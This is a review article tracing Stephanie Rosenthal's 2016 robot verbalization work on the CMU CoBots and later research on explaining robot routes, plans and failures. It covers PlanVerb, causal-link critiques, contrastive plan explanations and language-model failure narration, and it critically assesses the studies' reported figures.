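# Stephanie Rosenthal's verbalization work and its influence on explainable robotics

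## The 2016 system: narrating a route at the level of detail a person asks for

Verbalization is the process by which a robot converts its own experience into language. It belongs to explainable robotics, the study of how robots can make their behaviour understandable to the people around them. The idea came from a problem with robots in offices. When a robot arrives with a delivery, nobody can tell by looking at it which route it took, whether it used the elevator or where it was delayed. The robot's log files contain that information, but extracting it is slow for a developer and impractical for anyone else.

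In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) proposed that a robot should narrate its own plans and experiences in plain English and adapt the narration to the listener. A researcher looking for a bug wants every detail. An office worker may only want to know why the robot was late, and a person walking beside it may want its speed and the distance covered. Rosenthal and her colleagues knew of no robot that did this at the time.

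### The CoBots and the people who built them

The robots were the CoBots ("Collaborative Robots"), four mobile machines that Manuela Veloso's group ran in the office buildings of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They carried objects, delivered messages and escorted visitors. By the time Veloso, Biswas and colleagues described them in *CoBots* (2015), the robots had driven more than 1,000 km on their own over about three years.

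A CoBot has no hands, so it has to ask a person to press elevator buttons. Stephanie Rosenthal's 2012 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon dealt with planning that takes account of the humans a robot depends on, and she and Veloso worked out whom a CoBot should ask for help. It asks first at the elevator, where people are about to press the button anyway. If nobody helps, it chooses the best office occupant to fetch, based on the distance, how busy the person is likely to be and how recently the robot last asked. Tasks finished four minutes faster on average than when the robot only waited at the elevator.

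Many of the people in the building who dealt with the robot were not roboticists. In one two-week trial, more than 100 occupants registered to use a single CoBot, which completed 140 tasks. The robot already produced one kind of written report. In one version of the system, a CoBot that waited too long for help filled in an email template with its location and situation and sent it to the developers. Verbalization extended this kind of reporting to any listener and any trip.

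By 2016 Rosenthal was at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center that Carnegie Mellon operates. Sai Selvaraj was at the university's Robotics Institute, and Veloso was in its Computer Science Department.

### Thirty-six accounts of one route

A robot can describe the same route accurately in many ways. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso called the set of possible descriptions the verbalization space and defined it by three parameters. Abstraction is the vocabulary a description uses, locality is the part of the route it covers, and specificity is how much detail it gives.

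| Parameter | Setting | What the account contains |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Level 1 | Raw map coordinates |
| | Level 2 | Turn angles, distances and travel times |
| | Level 3 | Left turns, right turns and straight stretches |
| | Level 4 | Named places: rooms, corridors, bridges, the kitchen |
| Locality | Global Environment | The whole route, across all buildings and floors |
| | Region | The part of the route in one building or on one floor |
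| | Landmark | The part within a fixed distance of one place |
| Specificity | General Picture | Start and finish, total distance, total time, or some of these |
| | Summary | The same facts for each floor of each building |
| | Detailed Narrative | Every leg of the route |

The system has four levels of abstraction, three of locality and three of specificity, which give 36 combinations. Rosenthal and her two coauthors based these parameters on earlier research into how people give and follow directions, which had found that listeners need more detail at some points of a route than at others, and that landmarks help. That research had documented the need for adjustable accounts, but they believed nobody had yet written an algorithm to adjust them.

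The 2016 system works on a map that the robot already uses for navigation. The map is a pair *M* = ⟨*P*, *E*⟩. Each point in *P* has the form (*x*, *y*, *b*, *z*), where *x* and *y* give a position on a floor plan, *b* is the building and *z* is the floor. Each edge in *E* has the form ⟨*p*₁, *p*₂, *d*, *t*⟩ and joins *p*₁ to *p*₂, which are a distance *d* and a travel time *t* apart. A route is a start point, a finish point, an ordered list of waypoints where the robot turns, and the straight edges between them. The researchers added labels to the map that a person would recognise. Points have room numbers and room types, and lists of points make up corridors and bridges.

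A simple program could narrate such a route by reporting the distances and turns in order, starting with "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left" and continuing to the destination. That account would be correct but not much use to someone who thinks of the building in room numbers.

### From Office 3201 to Office 7416

The Variable Verbalization algorithm takes as input a route, the labelled map and a preference, which gives one setting for each parameter. In the worked example, the route runs from Office 3201, on the third floor of the Gates building, to Office 7416, on the seventh. The listener is a researcher in the lab whose preference is (Level 4, Global Environment, Detailed Narrative).

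1. The algorithm picks a vocabulary. Level 4 calls for the large one, with room numbers, room types, corridors and bridges. The vocabularies for the lower levels are much smaller: "points", "meters", "left turns" and the like.
2. It labels the route from the map. The points leading to the elevator become the 3200 corridor, those after it become the seventh-floor bridge, and so on.
3. It cuts the route down to the part that the listener cares about. Here that is all of it, so nothing goes.
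4. It divides what remains into segments, one for each phrase. Neighbouring points with the same label merge, which leaves seven segments: the first office, the 3200 corridor, the elevator, the bridge, the kitchen, the 7400 corridor and the second office.
5. It fills in a sentence template for each segment. The researchers wrote the templates by hand, one for corridors and bridges, one for elevators, one for rooms, one each for the start and the finish. Some offer two verbs, and the program picks one at random so that the account is less monotonous.
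6. It joins the phrases with the word "then".

The result begins "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor" and continues this way through all seven segments.

If a person walked with the robot on the seventh floor and wants to know how far that was, the preference becomes (Level 2, Region, General Picture). The algorithm labels the route with distances and times, discards everything outside the seventh floor, treats the rest as one segment and fills in one template: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." This account has almost no content in common with the previous one, although both describe the same trip.

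Choosing the vocabulary for a level of abstraction also determines which facts an account can include. On this route the robot turned right to reach the elevator and left at the kitchen, but the Level 4 account mentions neither turn. It also gives no times, so a robot that stood for ten minutes in the 7400 corridor would produce the same sentence as one that passed through without stopping.

### A narrator that works from the plan

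To test whether the algorithm varied its output, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso generated 24 random routes in the Gates building, half on one floor and half across several. They produced all 36 accounts of each route, 864 in total, and counted the words. Detailed Narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words depending on the other settings, Summaries between 14 and 21, and General Pictures between 10 and 18. Narrowing the locality shortened all three kinds of account.

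Summaries and General Pictures came out so close because a Summary has one phrase per floor, which makes it identical to the General Picture on a single-floor route. For half of the test routes, the 36 settings therefore yield at most 24 accounts that differ in content. This flaw is small and easy to repair. A larger limit is that nobody read any of the 864 accounts as part of the test. The word counts show that the settings affect the length of the accounts, but not whether hearing one would help an office worker understand the robot better.

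The algorithm worked from route plans, and the 2016 paper did not yet distinguish between future and past tense, so the same procedure could describe a route the robot was going to take or one it had taken. The travel times at Level 2 could likewise be expected or actual. The distinction matters only when a trip does not go to plan, but those are the trips people ask about.

In the paper's introduction, an office worker wants to know why the robot was late. To answer, a program needs the planned time, the actual time and a record of what happened in between. The algorithm's inputs are a route, a map and a preference, none of which records events such as a blocked corridor or a long wait for someone to press a button. It can therefore describe what the robot did but can't explain why it was late.

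Veloso, Biswas and colleagues already had the missing data. For the two-week trial, they had broken down each type of task into the time CoBot spent waiting for help at the start, riding the elevator, driving, standing behind obstacles and waiting for help at the end. The 2016 algorithm did not use this breakdown. If it had, the worker could have learned that the robot spent six minutes stuck behind a cart.

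### How people ask for an account

Office workers wouldn't ask for a route description by specifying (Level 2, Region, General Picture), so the parameters had to be connected to the way people talk. Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues addressed this a few months later in *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization* (2016), with Rosenthal and Veloso again as co-authors.

The researchers recruited 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them to imagine that the robot had just arrived at their office. In each of twelve rounds, a participant typed a request for a certain kind of account, saw a sample of what the robot might reply, and then typed a request for the opposite kind. This produced a corpus of 2,400 requests. One participant asked "How did you get here?", and another asked the robot to leave out the time and the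 office numbers.

The researchers treated the rest as text classification. They used six labels, a high and a low one for each of the three parameters, and trained standard classifiers to label a request from its words. The best, a logistic regression, was right 73.37% of the time. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, reached 72.11% using single words and 69% using pairs of words, which were too sparse in a corpus of this size. Guessing among six equally common labels would be right about 17% of the time, so the words in a request clearly help predict the label. Accuracy rose as the researchers added participants.

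Two features of the design inflate the number, though. The labels cover only the extremes and omit the intermediate settings (Level 2, Region and Summary), so the classifier never had to tell neighbouring settings apart. The survey questions also supplied some of the vocabulary. The instructions never mentioned verbalization or its parameters, but the question meant to elicit a request for a detailed account was "How would you ask the robot to thoroughly recount its path?" Participants who repeated "thoroughly" in their answers gave the classifier a keyword for detailed requests.

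In a demonstration of the trained system, a user asks the robot to tell exactly how it got there, and the word "exactly" helps produce a Detailed Narrative. The user then asks only about the open area, and the robot limits its account to that area. When the user asks it to rephrase in terms of what it computed, the robot describes the same stretch as pairs of coordinates.

With live users it did less well. Seven people, who had first heard an explanation of the three parameters, each conversed with the robot about four of its paths. For each path they tried to shift the account along one parameter after another, which made 84 exchanges. After each one they said whether the new account matched what they expected. The classifier chose the intended label in 46 of the 84, or 54.76%. Perera and colleagues cross-tabulated the labels with the users' verdicts:

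| | Matched | Almost matched | Did not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended label | 32 | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| Wrong label | 8 | 6 | 24 | 38 |
| All exchanges | 40 | 12 | 32 | 84 |

They reported an overall success rate of 64.28%, or 54 of 84 exchanges. This figure combines two standards. It counts all 46 exchanges in which the label was the intended one, including eight where the user said the account did not match, and adds eight in which the label was wrong but the user was satisfied. Some of these satisfied users had confused the parameters. One, told to ask for a shorter account, asked about the robot's whole path, got a longer account and was content with it.

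People's own verdicts are the better measure if the goal is to give them the account they want. By that measure, the robot succeeded in 40 of 84 exchanges (47.6%), or 52 (61.9%) counting near matches. In the other 32, the person did not get what they had asked for.

Perera and colleagues did not consider the classifier's errors a serious problem, since a user who gets the wrong account can ask again. They may well be right, and people do the same with each other. But the study scored each exchange separately and did not measure how many attempts a person needs or how soon they give up, and seven participants would hardly have been enough to do so.

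### The Future of Life Institute

The follow-up dialogue study has a funding link to AI safety. Perera and colleagues acknowledged partial funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, alongside the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Department of Defense. The original verbalization paper acknowledges only the Department of Defense, so there is no sign that the institute funded the concept itself.

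On 5 January 2017 Veloso presented both papers at the institute's Beneficial AI workshop. In *Transparency in Robot Autonomy*, Veloso (2017) described verbalization and expressive lights on the robot's body as two ways to make an autonomous machine transparent. One slide listed questions people might ask a CoBot. Some, such as which path it took or what happened by the elevator, correspond closely to the parameters of the verbalization space. The slide also included "Why are you late?", which there was still no method for answering.

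### Remembering what a listener already knows

The 2016 algorithm starts afresh with every request. Rosenthal and her co-authors wrote that a user might state a preference or that the system might infer one, and they named personalisation for the building's occupants as future work. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025) built a robot memory for individual users. It tracks what a person already knows about the robot and shortens explanations accordingly, which is slightly different from what Rosenthal and her co-authors had in mind.

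The memory is a list of short statements for each user, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". After every explanation, a large language model extracts what the user has presumably just learned and adds it to the list with a time stamp. When the user asks something new, the system retrieves stored statements whose similarity to the question meets a threshold. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are strings of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

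It also estimates the probability that the user still remembers a statement after time *t*, using the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in 1885, *P* = *e*^(−λ*t*). A designer can set the decay rate λ differently for, say, young and elderly users. The system weights these probabilities by how closely each statement fits the question, then uses the result to choose one of four instructions for the language model, which range from asking for a complete explanation to asking for a single sentence.

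Gebellí and colleagues compared three ways of searching the memory. The first searches with the user's question, the second with the robot's recent log entries. The third has the model write a full explanation, searches with that, and then has a second call to the model shorten it. They tried all three on simulated conversations with a kitchen assistant and a hospital patrol robot, 140 runs for each condition. The simulated user asked about two topics and came back a week or a month later with another question, either on one of those topics or on a new one. A good system should shorten the explanation in the first case and leave it alone in the second. With a medium similarity threshold, explanations shrank by these amounts against a version with an empty memory:

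| Search the memory with | Known topic, 1 week | New topic, 1 week | Known topic, 1 month | New topic, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 34.8% | 32.4% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| The robot's log entries | 45.7% | 26.2% | 39.6% | 20.7% |
| A full draft explanation | 39.0% | 2.5% | 25.8% | 4.3% |

Only the third method passes. Searching with the question cuts explanations by about a third whether or not the user knows the subject, because the question alone is a poor guide to what the user needs to hear. For example, the answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" depends on whether the apple was out of reach or the robot never saw it. The draft explanation contains the actual cause. Even so, at this threshold the third method found only about half of the relevant statements in memory. A looser threshold raised that to over 80% but also cut explanations on new topics by almost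 a quarter.

The simulation could not test whether users understood the shorter version, and a long-term study with real users is planned. In the 2016 system's terms, this system adjusts specificity but not abstraction or locality. It also assumes that a user who has heard an explanation has learned it, and it cannot store a user's preferences. The researcher in Rosenthal's lab who wanted a full account of every trip would therefore get shorter answers the more often she asked.

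## From describing what a robot did to giving reasons for its plan

*Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017), a master's thesis that Rosenthal and Veloso supervised, distinguishes descriptions from explanations. "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and adding "because it was the shortest path" makes it an explanation. A program can write the description from a record of the trip, but to write the explanation it also needs to know how the robot chose its route. The 2016 algorithm received only the finished route.

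Selvaraj argued that descriptions make a robot more transparent, but that people need explanations before they can trust it. The thesis explained how a CoBot that has just left an elevator works out which floor it is on, rather than the larger decision of which route to take.

A neural network assigns the robot's camera image to one of six floors. To explain the answer, a program finds the pixels that most affected it and runs a separate object detector over the same image. The program keeps the objects that lie mostly inside the important regions and also appeared in training pictures of that floor. A template then lists these objects in a sentence, such as one that begins "I am in floor 6 because I see pot at right bottom" and also mentions a sofa.

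The dataset had only 30 pictures, 12 of them for testing. The network classified all 12 correctly, but the program could not explain two pictures of the seventh floor because the detector found no objects in them. The program can also name only objects that the detector recognises. When Selvaraj inspected the important regions of one picture, the feature that distinguished the floor was a glass door, but none of the six floors' object lists includes a door. Such an explanation could therefore mention a chair when the network had relied mainly on a door.

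### Questions about a policy and about the next move

Two other groups published work on explaining robots' decisions in 2017. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, started from a robot's control policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Programmers label the functions in the controller's code, and the system uses the labels to describe the conditions under which the robot takes an action. People can ask about the policy in general or about a particular behaviour. The method works on hand-written rules and on policies learned by trial and error. One purpose was to let non-experts diagnose faults. The answers give the conditions for an action, but for a learned policy they don't explain why training produced that rule rather than another.

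In *WHY*, Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017) cited the verbalization space but objected that such accounts "did not explain the robot's reasoning". Their program uses the robot's position, sensor readings and target, along with a spatial model built up on earlier trips. It answers three questions a person walking with the robot might ask: why it did that, why it didn't do something else, and how sure it is.

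These answers are possible because of the way the robot's controller, SemaFORR, makes decisions. Fixed rules settle the easy cases, such as a wall directly ahead. In all other cases, small procedures called Advisors score every available move from 0 to 10, each according to a single aim, and the robot makes the move with the highest total. Korpan and colleagues gave an example with four Advisors and four moves, in which move 4 is a long step forward:

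| Advisor's aim | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Use areas that many past trips crossed | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

To explain move 4, the program calculates how many standard deviations each Advisor's score for the move lies from that Advisor's mean score. The formula is *t*ᵢₖ = (*c*ᵢₖ − *c̄*ᵢ)/σᵢ, where *c*ᵢₖ is Advisor *i*'s score for move *k*, *c̄*ᵢ is the Advisor's mean score and σᵢ is the standard deviation. The program treats Advisors with values between −0.75 and 0.75 as having contributed little and leaves them out. The Advisor for getting close to the target has a value of 1.49 and the one for going somewhere unfamiliar has −0.78, so the program includes both in its answer, which is that the robot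 moved forward a lot to get close to the target, although it did not want to go somewhere it had already been.

Keeping away from obstacles has a value of 0.71 and narrowly misses the threshold for inclusion in the explanation. But without that Advisor's scores, moves 3 and 4 would tie at 12 points each, and SemaFORR would choose between them at random. The explanation therefore omits a consideration that decided the outcome, even though the program had every number behind the decision.

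Korpan and colleagues tested the system on simulated trips to 230 destinations. It took less than 3 milliseconds per explanation, and the wording scored at about a sixth-grade level on a readability formula. It described the robot as "really" sure in only 2.44% of the decisions that the Advisors' scores settled. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs for such words by reviewing thousands of decisions. They had not yet tested the explanations on people.

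### PlanVerb: from routes to task plans

SemaFORR picks one move or turn at a time, but many other robots compute a whole task plan before they start, a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The planning program uses a description of each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects. It outputs a list of entries like "(goto r A B)", meaning that robot *r* goes from A to B. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) extended verbalization to such plans.

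The 2016 templates suited only trips through a building, so a robot with a different job would have needed new ones. PlanVerb needs only grammatical tags. Someone who knows the domain adds a few comment lines to each action, giving a verb, a subject and the complements. For a movement action, the verb line is "go / travel / move", the subject is the robot, and two more lines give the phrases for its origin and destination. The program picks one of the verbs at random, inserts the names from the plan and conjugates the verb in the past, present or future tense, so it can update the account as the robot carries out the plan.

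Canal and colleagues kept the three parameters of the verbalization space but redefined them for plans, and added a fourth, explanation:

| Parameter | Setting | What the account contains |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | A1 | Coordinates, durations and every detail of each action |
| | A2 | The same, with names in place of coordinates |
| | A3 | As A2, without durations |
| | A4 | Only the details that the sentence needs |
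| Locality | All plan | Every action |
| | Range of actions | For example, the third to the fifteenth |
| | Action or object | One type of action, or all actions that involve one object |
| Specificity | General Picture | Mainly the actions that achieve goals |
| | Summary | The whole plan, with repetitive actions merged |
| | Detailed Narrative | Every action separately |
| Explanation | E1 | No reasons |
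| | E2 | Immediate justifications |
| | E3 | Also deferred justifications, if they involve an action that achieves a goal |
| | E4 | Also the goals that actions achieve |
| | E5 | All deferred justifications |

That makes 180 combinations, compared with 36 in 2016. The reasons come from causal links, which join two actions when the first brings about a condition that the second needs. A later action is the immediate justification for an earlier action, and for all the actions between them, if each of these has a causal link to it. If an action in between lacks that link because it serves another purpose, the justification is deferred. In one of the paper's examples, a robot called Tomo goes to the office entrance to pick up the post there (immediate), so that it can later leave the post at the main desk (deferred).

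In another example, Tomo has to bring a paper to the kitchen counter, while a second robot, the narrator, has its own errands. The example combines the settings A3, All plan, Summary and E4.

1. The program separates the plan by robot. The planner had put one of the narrator's moves between two of Tomo's. With that out of the way, Tomo's moves are next to each other: kitchen shelf to coffee table, then coffee table to kitchen counter.
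2. It compares the two moves. The coffee table is the end of one and the start of the other, so the program merges them into a single move from shelf to counter and stores the coffee table as an intermediate stop.
3. It checks the causal links. Tomo has to be at the counter to leave the paper there, so leaving the paper is the immediate justification of the move.
4. It checks the goals, because E4 asks for them. Having the paper on the counter is one of them.
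5. It writes the sentence: Tomo will go from the shelf to the counter "(via coffee table)" in order to leave the paper there, which achieves the goal.

At A4, the narrative would no longer mention the coffee table. A Detailed Narrative would keep Tomo's two moves separate, with the narrator's move between them. The program also merges an action that a robot repeats on several objects, so three grasps become "grasp A, B, and C".

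A user can also ask about a single action. If the user asks why the robot went to the kitchen and the plan contains two trips there, PlanVerb prompts the user to specify which one they mean.

### The survey of 42 readers

Canal and colleagues tested PlanVerb on 42 people, more than half of whom had no experience with task planning. Each participant read two accounts of the same plan, in which two robots perform office tasks. E1 was a Detailed Narrative without reasons, and E4 was a Summary with justifications and goals. Two groups read the accounts in opposite orders and answered multiple-choice questions about why particular actions were in the plan.

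| | Detailed Narrative, no reasons | Summary with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About half | Over 80% |
| Highest score on one question | 61.90% | 97.62% |
| "Don't know" answers per question | 20–40% | At most 2.38% |
| Could find the reasons quickly (out of 5) | 2.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in own answers (out of 7) | 4.11 | 5.67 |
| Grammar (out of 5) | 4.19 | 4.17 |

The gap is large, but it can't all be attributed to the justifications, because the two texts also differed in summarisation. A shorter text with fewer intermediate stops is easier to search whether or not it gives reasons. A Summary at E1 would have separated the two effects, and PlanVerb can generate one with a change to a single setting.

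The questions also favoured the Summary. They asked for the reasons behind actions, which only the Summary stated, so a participant could answer by finding the right sentence. Still, the survey shows that people can understand PlanVerb's sentences well enough to pick out a reason. About half the answers were right even when the text gave no reasons. Office errands are familiar, and most people can guess why a robot picks up the post before going to someone's desk.

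A harder test would ask readers for something that neither text contains, such as what the robot would do if the kitchen were locked. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a study that took a step in this direction. Participants saw a picture of the scene and the robot's plan one action at a time, and had to guess which of three goals the robot was pursuing. The study varied the strategy for choosing which actions to reveal first.

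*Actor-Focused Interactive Visualization for AI Planning* (Dias Cantareira, Canal and Borgo, 2022) reports that more than a third of PlanVerb's participants asked for visual aids, and introduces a tool that shows a plan as icons on a timeline. The tool estimates how much closer each action brings each goal by running the planner twice, once from the state after the action and once without the action's effects. Participants also wanted better reasons, and Canal and colleagues reported a need for explanations that go "beyond making causality explicit".

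### When a causal link gives the wrong reason

In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz (2022) showed why causal links are not enough to explain a task plan. Their criticism applied to several systems, including an earlier workshop version of PlanVerb.

In the main example, a robot has to serve a coke and make sure that there is always coke in the fridge. The fridge has room for only one, so the robot serves the coke and then puts in a new one. Refilling requires an empty fridge, and serving the coke empties it, which creates a causal link between the two actions. A program that treats every causal link as a purpose will report that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge. This gets the reason backwards, even though the link is correct, because the empty fridge is a side effect of serving the coke that the robot has to repair.

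Sometimes no causal link connects an action to the reason for it. Suppose a robot passes too close to someone and then apologises. A robot can apologise at any time, so the apology has no precondition for the earlier action to satisfy. Anyone watching would still say that the robot apologised because it had come too close.

Lindner and Olz proposed a counterfactual test for both problems. They suppose that a fact that holds just before an action were false. If the robot could then reach its goals without that action, and perhaps without some later ones, the fact made the action necessary. For example, if there had still been coke in the fridge, the robot would not have needed to refill it. The robot can then explain that serving the coke *requires* refilling the fridge. The same test connects the apology to the close pass.

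Lindner and Olz tried this on a robot that asks someone to open a laboratory door, drives through and asks for the door to be closed again to keep noise out of the office. Computing the explanations for this three-step plan took 120 milliseconds. They proved that the test is NP-complete, and their computation grows exponentially with plan length, so longer plans could be a problem. Their method also does not solve the problem of skipping steps in a summary. Serving the coke enables refilling the fridge, and refilling puts coke in the fridge, but dropping the middle step would give the false explanation that serving the coke puts coke in the fridge.

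### Why this plan and not another

Even a causal link that gives the right reason explains only what an action does within the plan, not why the planner chose that plan over another. In Selvaraj's example, the robot could presumably have taken a street other than Fifth Avenue, and the plan for that street would have had equally valid causal links. "It was the shortest path" compares plans, so it can't be found in any single plan.

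The question "why did you do that" often implies "as opposed to something else", according to earlier work on explainable planning cited by Dias Cantareira and colleagues. The navigation program of Korpan and colleagues could make such comparisons between single moves. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (2025), Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, including Canal, set out to compare whole plans, which they said earlier work on verbalization had not done.

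Suppose someone asks a robot, "can you bring me a drink?" and several drinks are available. The robot computes a plan for each drink and records the plans in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of categories and relations that a program can reason with. Each plan has a cost, an expected duration and a number of tasks. The robot then uses logical rules to infer which plan has a lower cost, is faster or has fewer tasks, and which is better. An algorithm called ACXON retrieves the facts that differ between two plans and combines them into a text at one of three levels of specificity.

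The robot can use the comparison to justify its choice or to let the person decide, since the person may prefer the plan that the robot ranked lower. *From Woofs to Words* (2026) describes a robotic guide dog that also involves its handler before they set off. A task planner computes the plans, and a language model puts them into words for the handler.

ACXON's texts are accurate but hard to read. One begins "Plan X is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) gave such texts to the language model gpt-oss:20b with instructions to shorten and simplify them while keeping the meaning. The new version begins "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y" and then lists 28.20 time units, 12 tasks and a cost of 0 for Plan X, against 40.35,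 18 and 3 for Plan Y.

The plans came from a laboratory version of a factory job, in which a robot arm and a person inspect 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. The robot left any case it was unsure about for the person to check. The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person and compared all 153 pairs of runs. They also labelled each run as typical or atypical. For each of the three properties, a program found the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the runs (13 of the 18). A run counted as typical only if all three of its properties fell within these ranges.

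The language model changed the texts as follows, averaged over the 153 pairs. Readability is the Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher means easier to read, and similarity compares the new text with the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Specificity | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 28 | 18.7 | 87 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
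| Level 2 | 741.7 | 104.7 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| Level 3 | 1,788.6 | 131.8 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

An average Level 3 text would take about 12 minutes to read aloud, and the new version takes less than one. In one bad failure, the model turned 4,876 words into 941 that were harder to read than the original. Generating an explanation took 10 to 20 seconds, too slow for a natural conversation. When the researchers asked the model for a shorter version, it cut the Level 2 and Level 3 texts by a further 40 to 50%.

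Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues concluded that the new texts preserved the meaning, but their similarity measure can't show that. It counts the words that two texts share and ignores their order. "Plan X is shorter than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than Plan X" would get a perfect score, although they contradict each other. Checking each claim against the ontology would catch such a reversal. The researchers read the explanations, but mainly to look for unexpected formats or content, and they left a user study for later.

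A fluent sentence can also contain a term that the listener doesn't understand. The rewritten example does not mention that the "cost" of a run was the number of times the robot was unsure about a case, so a factory worker might well take it to mean money. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of the field, likewise warns that an explanation drawn from the planner's internal model may be of little use to someone who understands the task differently.

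The inspection runs also differ from the drinks example because Plan X and Plan Y had both already happened, and the robot had not chosen one over the other. The differences between them came from the order in which the person worked and how confident the robot had to be before it accepted its own result. From the comparison, a supervisor can learn that one run was slower and that the robot was unsure three times, but not what made it unsure in those cases.

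## Narrating from stored experience with language models

A plan records what a robot intends to do. DeChant and Bauer (2022) pointed out in *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language* that a plan is a fully reliable record of what the robot did only if every action goes as intended. If a robot drops a pot on the way to the stove, an account generated from its plan will still include the pot's arrival. To report the drop, or to explain why it was late, the robot needs an episodic memory, a stored record of past events that it can search to answer questions.

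### A kitchen robot with a log

In 2017, Zhu, Perera and colleagues, including Veloso, extended verbalization from office corridors to a kitchen in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. The robot was ARMAR-III, a two-armed humanoid on a mobile base at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The researchers wanted people to be able to find out what had happened when a task took too long or went wrong, which the 2016 algorithm could not report. Their system works in five stages.

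1. **Event log.** While the robot works, a program writes an entry for each significant event. An action from the plan becomes ⟨"action", name, parameters, start time, stop time⟩. Other entries cover a stretch of driving, a hand movement, or an object that the robot grasped or released.
2. **Choice of parameters.** The user's query supplies a time, the objects of interest and a value for each of three parameters: semantic level, abstraction and specificity.
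3. **Filtering.** The program keeps only the entries that match the query.
4. **Fusion with knowledge of the surroundings.** The program looks up coordinates on maps of the furniture, of marked spots such as the table's centre, and of movable objects, and substitutes the name of the nearest one. For the direction of a hand movement it compares angles instead. If **r** is the movement and **o** points from the hand's starting position to a marked spot, the angle is θ = arccos(**r**·**o** / |**r**||**o**|), and the spot with the smallest angle gives the direction.
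5. **Sentence generation.** The program fills in hand-written templates, as in 2016.

The semantic level is a new parameter that replaces locality. It determines whether the account covers the actions in the plan or the individual movements, and the other two parameters apply only to movements. Locality had selected which part of the experience to describe. The filter now does this, selecting by time and object.

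A concise account includes the sentence "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand" and the time this took, 4 seconds. A detailed one gives the distance a hand moved, down to a millionth of a millimetre.

The log includes start and stop times, so a listener can find the step that caused a delay. Failures are harder to find because the log entries have no field for whether an action succeeded. The program registers a grasp whenever the fingers close far enough, so a hand that closed on nothing could well produce the sentence "I grasped vitaliscereal." Zhu and colleagues did not run into this problem because they tested the system in a simulation in which the robot's skills never failed.

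### Networks that learned to recount

Other researchers replaced the templates with neural networks trained on examples. *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes a network from Karlsruhe that compares a question such as "Where have you seen the red cup?" with numerical codes for the robot's past experiences.

DeChant and Bauer, at Columbia University, used ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks designed to teach robots to follow instructions. They reversed its purpose by training networks to produce descriptions from recordings. They then checked 50 summaries for each kind of input. When the input was the planner's own list of actions, 98% of the summaries had no errors, compared with 38% when it was video frames alone. When one network turned the frames into a list of actions and a second summarised the list, 54% had no errors. Putting a list of actions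 into a sentence was therefore close to solved by 2022, but working out from video what had happened was not.

DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023), in *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, trained a single network for both tasks. It correctly answered 95.4% of yes/no questions about objects in virtual rooms it had trained in and 90.7% in new rooms. The share of longer narratives that exactly matched the correct text fell more, from 85.0% to 47.5%.

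The network often made the same mistake across its outputs. In one episode, it mistook a book for a pen in the short summary, the long summary, and its answer to a question. A user who tried to check the summary by asking about it would have received the same wrong information.

### Explaining failures with a language model

Large language models removed the need to train a network for each robot. They also had a larger role than in the ontology-based narration of robot plans, where a model only reworded facts that a logical program had already derived. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) uses the model to infer what went wrong.

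REFLECT condenses a robot's recordings into three levels. The lowest level lists the objects in each image with their states and relative positions, and labels sounds. The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed and captions each one. The top level keeps only the situation at the end of each subgoal, such as "put pot in sink".

GPT-4 first checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If the robot missed one, GPT-4 receives the captions up to that point and writes an explanation. In one example, a robot tries to put a pot on the stove at 00:44, but its gripper is empty. The captions include the sound of something dropping at 00:36, so the model can trace the failure to that moment. If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan, such as putting the pot on the fourth burner but turning on the second.

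Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 failures in simulation and 30 with a real robot arm that a person controlled remotely. In simulation, where the system received perfect information about objects, human judges found the explanations correct and informative for 88.4% of execution failures and 84.2% of planning failures. Plans to correct an execution failure succeeded 79.1% of the time with an explanation and 41.9% without one.

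With the real arm, REFLECT's score for execution failures was 68.8% (11 of 16 cases) with sound and 50% (8 of 16) without it, so the benefit of sound rests on a difference of three recordings. Every recording in the dataset contained a failure, so the scores don't measure how often REFLECT would report a failure that never happened.

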